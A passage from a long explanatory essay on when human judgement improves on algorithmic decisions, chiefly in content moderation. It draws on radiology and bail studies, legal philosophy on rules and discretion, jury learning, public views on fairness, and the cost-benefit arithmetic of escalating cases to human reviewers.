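Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship, and α is a small tolerance. A patient's group may still be a good guide to their risk, but within the group, none of the algorithms helps much in identifying who is ill. If a person's verdicts correlate with the outcomes within the group, the person has picked up something that the algorithms missed.

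The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 X-rays, nearly 30%, so they couldn't distinguish between these patients. All three radiologists could to some extent, and their verdicts on this group correlated better with the reference verdicts than the algorithms' did.

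In this sense, human judgement could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients, but that doesn't mean that this many would have received a better diagnosis. The radiologists' reported error rates imply that 106 of the 148 X-rays showed a collapse and 42 did not, which gives the following counts.

| Reader | Correctly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 0 | 0 | 106 |
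| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | 107 |

If each radiologist had overruled the algorithms at every disagreement, two would have gained one correct diagnosis and the other would have lost nine. Yet their verdicts were informative. When the first radiologist cleared an X-ray, the chance of a collapse fell from 72% to 49%. A 49% chance is too high to send the patient home, but it could be a good reason for another scan.

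The radiologists saw only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had, so they weren't using side information. A better algorithm might learn to find the signs they used. The reference verdict was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three being tested may have been predicting both whether the lung had collapsed and how their colleagues would read the image.

### Where the test goes wrong in moderation

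The problem with colleagues' votes is worse in moderation. If a platform takes its reference verdicts from the last action in its log, as Alipour and colleagues did on Reddit, a moderator who usually acts last will pass easily because most of the verdicts she is tested against are her own. A separate panel is better, but it may share the moderator's prejudices. Suppose the whole team dislikes a user because of an old quarrel. The moderator flags his posts, the panel upholds her, and the software, which has no record of the quarrel, scores his posts the same as anyone else's. She passes the test because her judgement adds information about how the panel will rule, though it may add none about whether the posts broke the rules.

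This matters less when the rule is unclear, because the platform then wants reviewers who can predict the panel's decision. When a fact is missing, the platform needs evidence from outside the team, such as what the recipient of an apparent threat says about the sender.

Poor matching can make a reviewer pass the test even when their judgement adds no information. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the expert had no private information, so the test should have detected expertise only 5% of the time. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, however different the cases were, it detected expertise every time. A platform would make the same mistake if it paired a post that scored 0.62 with one that scored 0.78. A moderator who used the same cues as the software would tend to flag the second post and usually be right, and would therefore appear to have extra information. The platform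 should discard posts that have no close match, even though this leaves fewer pairs to test.

A moderator may also pass the test only because the software lacks information it could easily be given. If the moderator can open the thread and the software receives a single comment, nine right out of ten might only mean that threads are useful. The platform can check this by giving the software the thread, scoring the posts again and building new pairs. In the simulated example with X and U, the test detected the expert's knowledge of U 94% of the time. With U among the inputs, the test indicated expertise only 3% of the time, no more often than chance allows.

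If the moderator's advantage disappears in the same way, the platform may do better to give the software the thread than to pay someone to read it. If the advantage remains, she may know something that nobody has written down, such as how members of this community tease one another. Either result applies only to the inputs used in that test, so a moderator who passed against a keyword filter would need to be tested again if the platform replaced it with a language model that reads whole conversations.

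Moderators also act on the posts they judge, which makes the test harder to apply. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, which adapted the test to student advising at Georgia State University. They examined 20 types of advice, using records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. Five types were related to students' later grades or enrolment in ways that the university's administrative data couldn't explain, though all five only narrowly met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

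The advisers may have been using what students told them in meetings. But the advice itself could also have changed the outcome, whichever students received it. Or the students who asked for help with next term's timetable may have already intended to return. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind alone can't separate these explanations, so they also read the advisers' notes. The notes described students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which supports the first explanation.

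A removal likewise changes what happens next in a thread, and it brings back the selective labels problem. A platform could avoid both problems by asking moderators for verdicts, with a short note of their reasons, and recording them without acting on them. It couldn't leave posts that might be real threats untouched, so it would have to run the cleanest version of the test on less dangerous material.

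### From useful information to useful overrides

A moderator can pass the test with verdicts that are only slightly informative, but her overrides must meet the higher broken-leg standard, which requires the software to be wrong more often than right when she overrules it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that the same condition determines whether a person and a more accurate algorithm do better together than either does alone, as long as their shared verdict stands whenever they agree.

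One of the seven reanalysed clinical studies shows how a person can have useful information and still be less accurate than an AI. Radiologists read knee scans, then saw a simulated AI's reading, then gave a final verdict. The AI was wrong 20% of the time overall, but 44% of the time when it disagreed with the radiologist's first reading. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning of an AI error, but the AI was still more likely to be right than the radiologist in these cases. The radiologists mostly kept to their own readings, correctly in 202 cases and wrongly in 238. Their final verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

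In three of the seven studies, the doctors and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and when the doctors kept to their own judgement against the AI's, they were wrong more often than right.

The paired posts hide this problem because one post in every useful pair is harmless, and a real queue may have a very different mix. Suppose a moderator flags 75% of the posts that break the rules and 25% of those that don't. When she flags exactly one post in a useful pair, it is the right one 90% of the time, so with enough pairs she would pass easily. Suppose she can then overrule the software on 1,000 posts it has marked for removal, 960 of them correctly. She would correctly restore 30 of the 40 harmless posts, but wrongly restore 240 that broke the rules. If only half of the 1,000 posts had broken the rules, she would correctly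 restore 375 and wrongly restore 125.

The emergency patients are a real example of information that is useful in some cases and not in others. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted them into seven groups that short decision trees couldn't divide any further. The doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within these groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily have been chance.

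The researchers also tried consulting the doctor in only one of the seven groups, the one where the doctors' judgement seemed to add most, and automating the other 86% of decisions. This policy admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need to be in hospital, compared with 77% for the doctors. But it admitted only 97.4% of the patients who did need to be there, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and clinical guidelines call for at least 99%.

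## What counts as a good decision when people disagree about the answer?

When people disagree about values or what a rule means, as with the eleven civil replies, no later event can settle the dispute, and two panels might rule in opposite ways. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about how to decide such cases well, mostly with judges in mind. Much of the argument is about how free the person deciding should be to depart from a general rule.

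### When a general rule gives the wrong answer

Aristotle defended departures from written rules in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, he argued, but some matters vary too much for any general statement to be right every time. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, and a judge who meets an unusual one should decide it as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

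Suppose a forum bans a slur, and a user quotes it to ask how to respond to the man who shouted it at her. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have allowed her post, so an equitable moderator keeps it. Equity helps less with a gay man who greets his friends with a slur, because the people who wrote the rule may never have agreed whether they were banning contempt or the word itself. Legislatures, too, often pass a law without agreeing on what some of its clauses mean, as the American law professor Aziz Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

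Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "No more than five replies to the same user in a day" is a rule, and "no harassment" is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained that authorities decide what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards, when somebody applies it to a case. The five-reply rule would punish a user who needed six replies to help a stranger fix a computer, and allow four vicious ones. The standard can handle both cases, but the result depends on who applies it.

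Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, show both problems. According to Manchanda and colleagues, the county once set bail for minor offences by a rigid schedule, so it jailed many people who couldn't afford to pay. A court-approved settlement in 2019 greatly reduced this and gave magistrates more discretion. But that discretion also allowed the disagreements between magistrates seen in the matched cases.

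Reuben Binns makes a stronger claim for discretion in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He also sees a tension between individual justice and consistency, and warns that some people may get more human judgement than others. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives the example of content moderation, where a select few users get human review while the rest get automated estimates.

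Binns's argument doesn't support every human decision. If intuition is recognition, a moderator who decides at a glance is also generalising from earlier cases. Individual justice would require the moderator to consider the particular user and post, which is hard to do in 19 seconds.

In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) raises the related objection that predictive algorithms rely on patterns in whole populations, while the law is committed to evaluating the individual. Huq replies that a machine can also use evidence about an individual, and that people generalise too. But he accepts part of the objection, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed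 if the screen had been another colour.

Huq argues that the owner's kind of evidence is good enough for a prediction, but that punishing people on that basis doesn't deter them. If a platform removes a post because nine in ten posts from similar accounts broke the rules, the user gains nothing by behaving better. Users have a reason to write differently when removal depends on what the post says. A language model that reads the post can also base its decision on what it says, as a moderator can, so the argument counts against judging users by their type, whether a person or a machine does it.

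### What rules protect

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepted that rules sometimes give wrong answers, but defended following them anyway. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban keeps out some well-behaved dogs and does nothing about other nuisances. The owner could instead tell the doorman to admit any dog that seems harmless, but if the doorman judged dogs poorly or let in his friends' dogs, customers might be better off with the ban.

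Moderation rules have the same advantages. A user who reads "no more than five replies" knows what to avoid, but with "no harassment" she has to guess what a moderator will count as harassment. A rule also limits a moderator's power, because other people can see when the moderator breaks it. If every case can be an exception, a moderator can spare friends and punish rivals without clearly doing wrong.

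Rules also promote equal treatment, but only of cases they class as the same. A ban on a slur treats a bigot who uses it and a friend who uses it affectionately the same way. Whether that is fair depends on whether moderators should judge the word itself or how it is used, and people disagree about that.

Moderators can provide some of these benefits without a detailed rule by giving reasons. Huq cites Schauer's observation that giving a reason commits a person to something general. If a moderator writes that she kept the greeting because the two men were friends, the next pair of friends can hold her to that reason, which they couldn't do if she had said only that the post "felt fine".

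Kaplow also considered how often a type of case comes up. Suppose a detailed rule on repeated replies takes 60 hours to write and cuts each decision from five minutes to two. The rule saves time overall only after 1,200 cases. A large platform might reach that number in a day, but a forum with 20 such cases a year would need 60 years, so it is better off with a general rule such as "no harassment".

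The lawyers Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have suggested that machines could remove this trade-off by issuing "micro-directives", instructions as precise as a rule but tailored to each situation. Huq objects that they assume the law has a single goal, such as efficiency. A platform that wants to protect both free speech and the people it hurts would first have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

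### Whether a moral intuition is evidence

No outcome can show whether a moderator is right to feel that a post is cruel, but the feeling might still be evidence. Peter Railton argues for this possibility in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). Psychologists and philosophers had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic emotional responses. Railton draws on neuroscience that describes the emotional system as a flexible learner that builds and keeps revising a picture of what is good and bad in a situation. If so, an experienced person may sense what matters before being able to name it, as the nurses did with sick babies.

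*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, accepts that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, but argues that anyone who appeals to them must still give reasons to trust them. One such reason would be that the person learned from the right signals. A moderator who learns from the approval of a forum's regulars learns what they like, which isn't the same as what is fair.

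Debunking arguments go further and trace an intuition to a cause unrelated to right and wrong, such as disgust, unfamiliarity or loyalty to a group. They show that the person would have had the intuition whether or not it was true, like the laptop owner's belief about the screen, though it may still be true. Levari's mock ethics board gives this worry some support, because what its members considered unethical depended partly on what else they had just seen.

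Suppose a moderator reads the gay man's greeting and immediately feels that it should be removed. On Railton's view, her unease may come from hundreds of threads where somebody stopped posting after the word appeared. A debunker would suggest that she has mostly seen the word used as an insult, knows nobody who uses it fondly, and is reacting badly to the word itself. She would feel the same either way, so she can't tell which explanation is right by examining the feeling.

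The moderator can learn more about her unease by imagining changes to the case. If it goes away when she sees the friends reply in kind, it depends on how they take the greeting, which bears on whether the greeting does harm. If it persists even in a private group where every member uses the word, she is probably reacting to the word alone. If it depends on whether she likes the writer, she should disregard it. Imagined variations may mislead her, so a platform could get better evidence by showing different versions of a post to different moderators.

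Even if the moderator's intuition passes, it is evidence only about how the greeting affects people, not about whose wishes the platform should put first.

### Telling noise from a difference in values

Two moderators who disagree about the greeting may have different values, or one of them may have been tired. A platform needs to know which, because averaging many verdicts reduces random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, but settles a difference in values in favour of the larger group.

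Repeated judgements help to separate the two. Suppose two moderators each judge the same 100 posts twice, weeks apart, with the repeats hidden among other posts. Each gives the same verdict both times on 90 posts, but on average they agree with each other on only 70. If they had the same settled view of every post and differed only through random slips, they would agree with each other on about 90. Where their settled views are opposite, they would agree only when one of them slipped, about 10% of the time. If *s* is the share of posts on which their settled views match, then

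0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.7

so *s* is 0.75. They have a lasting disagreement about roughly 25 of the 100 posts. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every post, and people probably waver more on ambiguous ones.

A lasting disagreement can still be about the facts or the meaning of the rule. To check, the platform can show both moderators the full thread, then have someone with authority explain the rule, and count the remaining disagreements after each step. It should also ask moderators both what the rule requires and what it ought to require. If they agree on what it requires but not on what it ought to require, they probably have different values. Asking only what the rule requires would miss this difference, because a moderator may follow a rule they disagree with.

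Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, provide evidence that much disagreement about online abuse reflects consistent differences between people rather than noise. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the ratings were reduced to "toxic" or "not toxic", people disagreed 35.9% of the time. The researchers then tried to predict each person's ratings of new comments. A standard model, which made one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's gender, race, politics and other group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying the individual rater reduced it to 0.61.

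Nobody can predict random slips, so the improvement must come from stable differences between people. These could be differences in values, or some people may give higher ratings for the same opinion. Less than a third of the improvement came from knowing people's groups, so a person's race or politics is a rather poor guide to what they will find toxic.

### Choosing whose judgement decides

Companies usually train a moderation model on posts that several people have labelled, and treat the majority's label as correct. This gives some groups more say than others. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about 74% of the people who rated a typical comment were White. The researchers propose an alternative, jury learning, in which someone must openly choose whose judgement the model should follow.

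The model first learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A moderator or developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and uses the median. The jurors never see or discuss the comment, so the verdict is a forecast of their separate first reactions. If those reactions come from unfamiliarity or disgust, the software will reproduce them.

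The choice of jury can decide whether a post stays up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model predicts one in four younger gay users would vote to remove the friendly greeting, compared with three in four older gay users and three in four other users. The post comes down if more than half of the 12 jurors vote to remove it.

| Jury | Younger gay users | Older gay users | Other users | Votes to remove | Result |
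|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gay users | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | removed |
| Equal thirds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | removed |
| Gay users, mostly older | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7 | removed |
| Gay users, mostly younger | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 | stays up |

The last two juries both leave the decision to gay users but reach opposite verdicts, so "let the affected group decide" isn't specific enough to settle the case. The software can also search for a counterfactual jury, the one that reverses a verdict with the fewest changes in membership. For the mostly older jury, replacing two of the older users with younger ones would be enough, because the expected vote would then be six to six. A platform can use this to see how much the verdict depends on its choice of jury.

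Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 designs. Thirteen of those 16 moderators aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-White members on their juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, or about nine seats in 12. The form may have contributed to this, because it listed seven racial categories and a moderator who wanted balance could fill one seat from each.

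On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard model's decisions. Raters had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%). However, the researchers compared different kinds of model as well as different groups of people. The jury model was more accurate than the standard one even at predicting the original raters' average rating, so some of the reversals may have come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. A cleaner test would run the jury model twice, once with the original mix of people and once with the mix the moderators chose.

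None of this shows that the new verdicts were better, since the method is meant for cases where people disagree about what "better" means. Its advantage is that users can see whose judgement the platform followed and object to it. Gordon and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that someone could fill a jury with racists, and that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position or accepting blame.

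### Is there a claim to a human decision?

Some people think everyone is entitled to have a person make important decisions about them, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. European data protection law contains a version of this right. Huq considers the possible justifications, mainly for decisions by governments, and rejects all of them as grounds for a general right.

Accuracy can't justify a right to a human decision where machines make fewer errors. Dignity is a more promising ground, but Huq doubts that people always find a human decision more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to let a powerful stranger air and judge their failings in a few minutes, and may prefer an impersonal system. Others may want a person to decide because a person can show mercy. But Huq argues that officials can choose whether to show mercy, so nobody can claim it as a right.

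The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost the chance of housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq replies that reviewing one person's case leaves the faulty system in place, and that spending the money on audits and better data might prevent more errors. Huq may be right about the total number of errors, but an applicant who needs a home now can't wait for a better system. An agency can also review individual cases while it improves the system, as the Allegheny hotline needed to.

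Huq makes an exception for decisions with an ethical element. He thinks machines are unsuitable for these and didn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. He was writing in 2020 about systems that make predictions from past data. Current language models can argue either side of the slur case fluently, but a good argument doesn't give a model, or a moderator, the authority to choose between two groups of users.

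His alternative, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", is also hard to apply to such cases. An engineer can calibrate a model that predicts whether a defendant will miss court, because the court records who turns up. To calibrate a model that judges the greeting, the platform would first have to decide whose verdict counts as correct.

This still doesn't mean that a person must look at every disputed post. Huq notes that people build their judgements into a machine when they choose its data and goals, so its decisions reflect human reasons. But those people made their choices before anyone had seen the disputed post. Huq accepts that a human decision at the end keeps the law open to revision, but he thinks institutions can allow for revision elsewhere. A platform could have a panel that hears objections and can change the rule for everyone.

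Other scholars have looked beyond the right to a human decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to protect either accuracy or dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. Solove and Matsumi (2023), however, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, because they think it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

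For the gay man whose greeting is removed, being able to challenge the ban seems more valuable than a guarantee that a person applied it, because a human reviewer who must enforce the ban will reach the same result as the software.

### What people regard as fair

Public opinion is relevant to this debate. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights partly by broad political support. Public opinion also matters to platforms, because users may ignore or evade decisions they consider illegitimate.

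Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans think a human judge is fairer than an AI one. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read about a man called John who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost, but the researchers varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the judge reached the decision. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

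Participants rated AI judges 0.47 points lower than human ones. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. In both experiments, a hearing and an understandable decision each added about 0.3 points. An AI judge that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither, though a human judge who offered both scored highest.

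The gap between human and AI judges was somewhat larger for sentencing, which requires moral evaluation, than for a camera refund, which mostly doesn't, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. People seemed to doubt mainly whether the AI was accurate and thorough, even though the text described both kinds of judge as highly accurate. If so, the preference for human judges could weaken as people see AI perform well, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests.

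*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared different amounts of human involvement in decisions on police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The 1,598 participants, all in the United States, each saw one of four arrangements applied to all three kinds of decision, without learning the outcome of any case.

| Who decides | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
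|---|---|
| A person who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| A person alone | 4.89 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

All four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, and the difference between the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. People apparently thought it about as fair for an official to follow the algorithm most of the time as to work without it. This supports Green's warning about ineffective oversight, because a platform could gain much of the perceived fairness of human review with reviewers who rarely examine a case.

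Participants also expected the arrangement in the top row to be the most accurate, which explained much of its lead. But in Vaccaro's pooled experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The public may therefore prefer this arrangement partly because they overestimate its accuracy. Expected accuracy didn't explain the low rating for the algorithm alone, so some people may object to leaving a person out of the decision however accurate the algorithm is.

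*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared how legitimate people considered Facebook moderation by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. According to Stanford HAI's summary, participants considered expert panels the most legitimate, even though they considered algorithms the most impartial.

Contractors and user juries were also rated below the expert panels, so human judgement alone wasn't enough to earn the highest rating. Expertise may explain the difference, though when a dispute is over values, it is less clear what the relevant expertise is. An average rating can also hide the views of the people a decision affects most. If most users are happy for a panel to ban every use of a slur, the panel will score well, even if the gay users who greet each other with the word had no say in the decision.

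## Which cases should go to a person, and how should the review be organised?

Even where users prefer a human decision, a platform can't give every post a careful review, so it has to choose which posts to send to human reviewers. Escalating a post is worthwhile when the expected reduction in harm from errors outweighs the effort of reviewing it.

### Working out when review pays

Suppose wrongly removing a harmless post costs 1, wrongly keeping a violation costs 4, and the software gives a post a 20% chance of breaking the rules. If the platform keeps the post, its expected loss is 0.20 × 4 = 0.80. If it removes the post, the expected loss is 0.80 × 1, which is also 0.80. Now suppose the available moderator removes 15% of harmless posts and misses 25% of violations. After a review, the expected loss is

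(0.80 × 0.15 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.25 × 4) = 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32

Review therefore saves 0.48, and the platform should escalate the post if a review costs less than that.

If a post has a 2% chance of being a violation, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.08. Review would raise that to about 0.17, because nearly all such posts are harmless and the moderator would wrongly remove about one in seven of those. Escalating these posts would therefore increase the expected loss even if the moderator were unpaid.

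| Chance of violation | Software's better choice | Loss without review | Loss with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | keep | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 8% | keep | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 20% | either | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 35% | remove | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 50% | remove | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 80% | remove | 0.20 | 0.83 | −0.63 |

With these figures, free review helps between about 5% and 46%. If each review costs 0.20, the range shrinks to between 11% and 35%.

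In the 50% row, the moderator's review doesn't change what the platform should do, even though the software's estimate is as uncertain as it can be. A missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, so the platform should remove any post with more than a 20% chance of violation. If the moderator clears a post that started at 50%, the chance falls to about 23%, which is a large drop but still above the threshold for removal.

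Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the software's choice after learning the person's verdict. That value is zero if no verdict would change the best action, however much the person knows. A moderator could therefore pass the swap test easily and still not be worth consulting about posts with a certain score.

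The researchers compared an X-ray classifier with five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of a radiologist and a condition. When a false alarm and a missed disease were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's information tended to be most valuable where it improved the prediction most, in all 25 pairings. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, using the same readings, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value for any X-ray in 18 of the pairings. Even among the X-rays where the radiologist and the software disagreed most, the radiologist's reading would have left the best action unchanged in 97% of cases.

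### What the calculation assumes

The rule works only if about 20% of the posts that score 20% break the platform's rules. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that people had already rated. When the model gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. A platform can correct such scores by comparing them with reference verdicts, but in Yadav's test this removed only part of the error.

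The example also uses the same moderator error rates for every post. In practice, people probably make more mistakes on ambiguous posts, especially when they have 19 seconds and can't see the thread. If the moderator removed 30% of harmless posts and missed 40% of violations, the gain at a 20% chance of violation would halve to 0.24. A platform that hurries its reviewers to save money therefore gets less from each review.

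Before anyone can do the calculation, someone must also decide what counts as a violation and how bad each error is. For the gay man's greeting, a "20% chance of violation" might mean that one in five raters would remove it. The calculation would then treat a disagreement about values as uncertainty about a fact.

Finally, a review costs the moderator's wages and, when the queue is full, also delays other posts. If a moderator could be reading posts with a gain of 0.48, a post with a gain of 0.10 should wait or go to the software. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, a 2024 paper, points out that fixed thresholds ignore changes in the number of posts and in reviewers' capacity.

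Delay can also cause harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between a post and its moderation label on Bluesky in 2025. The median was 5.5 seconds for pornography, which software labels, and 10.8 days for threats, which people label. Some of that time passed before anyone reported the threat, but a correct decision after ten days still does little for someone who received a real one. A platform could hide possible threats until a moderator has read them, though this would also hide some jokes.

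### Learning to defer

Software that escalates the posts it is least sure about doesn't consider whether a moderator would do any better. Computer scientists have developed a method called learning to defer to deal with this. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The system learns to judge posts and also learns which posts to hand over. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the quantity that the system tries to minimise as

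loss = 1[ρ(X) = 0] × (machine's error cost) + 1[ρ(X) = 1] × (person's error cost)

Here ρ(X) is 0 if the machine decides case X and 1 if the person does. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula includes only the errors of whoever decides each case.

Suppose the software judges 70% of jokes in a gaming forum correctly and 60% of jokes in Hungarian. The available moderator knows the forum and judges 90% of its jokes correctly, but can't read Hungarian and gets only half of those jokes right. Escalation by confidence would send the moderator the Hungarian jokes first. A system that had learned to defer would send the gaming jokes and keep the Hungarian ones, at least until the platform hired someone who could read Hungarian.

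To learn this, the system needs examples of moderators' decisions and reference verdicts. Normal operation supplies these unevenly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when a platform accepts a language model's answer without review, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was correct. If the model misreads a new slang word with high confidence, it may never escalate a post that would reveal the mistake. A platform can guard against this by also sending moderators a random sample of the decisions the software made with high confidence.

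The method is also limited because it gives each case to either the machine or the person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs examples in which each has different information and the answer depends on both. In these examples, even the best possible rule for choosing between them makes avoidable mistakes. For the football fan's "you're dead when I see you", the software might have a record of the account threatening strangers, while the moderator knows that these two users are brothers, and the best decision would use both facts.

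Deferral can also change how well people judge. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of whichever category was rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer category made up about 3% of the training images, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of that category's cases, though they were supposed to defer only 10% of cases overall.

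The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% correctly. Similarly, they were less accurate on the images that were not smooth when those made up the majority. People seem to have expected a more even mix, so a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves. This resembles the shift in Levari's dot experiment.

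The participants were not professionals, and they were judging galaxies rather than insults. But a moderator whose queue is almost all violations might start approving some of them just because it seems unlikely that every post is bad. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, though they didn't test whether this helps.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

A platform can also train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine language models, all now old. The predictor used the probabilities the first model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the case as inconclusive. It then escalated the verdicts most likely to be mistakes.

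For GPT-4o mini, the paper reports that the new method cost $38 on a set of test posts, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict and $132 for escalating by the best simple measure of confidence. These figures overstate the saving because the paper's cost formula leaves each caught error out of the cost of mistakes and then subtracts the cost of that error again. If each caught error counts only once, the published figures imply a cost of about $123 for the new method and about $220 for simple confidence. The new method was still much better than simple confidence at choosing posts to escalate, but it saved almost nothing compared with trusting every verdict.

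This follows from the cost of a review, which the researchers set at about 64% of the cost of an error. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and even then escalation would be worthwhile only for verdicts with at least a 64% chance of being wrong. If reviews cost less or errors were more serious, the same predictor could be well worth using.

Distinguishing two kinds of "inconclusive" answer may be more useful for ambiguous posts. The models could answer that the evidence was insufficient, for example because a transcript was missing, or that the policy didn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rules. If context is missing, a moderator can look for it, such as the exchange before a possible threat. But if nobody has decided whether eleven civil replies count as harassment, sending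 every such case to a moderator would only produce improvised rules.

The models gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases, and *RuleSafe-VL* found that models are often poor at recognising when evidence is missing. A platform should therefore treat the labels as one clue to where a post should go, and let moderators correct them.

### Confidence and disagreement

If a system escalates only doubtful cases, many posts that most need discussion may never reach a person, because a model can be confident about a post that divides people. In Yadav's data, only 59% of raters called the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" toxic, but the cheap model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic.

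Yadav tested how well the model's doubt identified the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Given one comment from that quarter and one from the rest, the model was less confident about the disputed comment only 46% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance. Yadav warns that confidence can be inversely related to human disagreement, though in this test the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. Even so weak a relationship makes confidence useless for finding contested posts.

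The model did better when Yadav asked it six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. When its answers to several of these were uncertain, people were more likely to disagree about the comment. This measure picked out the disputed comment 75% of the time. On a different hate speech collection, it did so only 52% of the time, so a platform would need to test its questions on its own posts. Yadav examined only one such model in detail, and the confidence scores of some specialised toxicity classifiers tracked disagreement well without extra questions.

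In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried a different approach on 1,000 items from the same hate-speech collection. They gave one language model five sets of instructions, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following community norms. Each version wrote a verdict and its reasons, and the researchers compared the verdicts and the reasons to see how similar they were.

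The researchers were most interested in cases where the reasons were similar but the verdicts differed. Two versions might both include the facts that a man greeted his friends with a slur and that they took it kindly, yet differ on whether to allow the post. This may indicate a conflict of values, whereas different readings of the post could mean that a fact is missing. The researchers caution that the pattern doesn't prove why people disagree.

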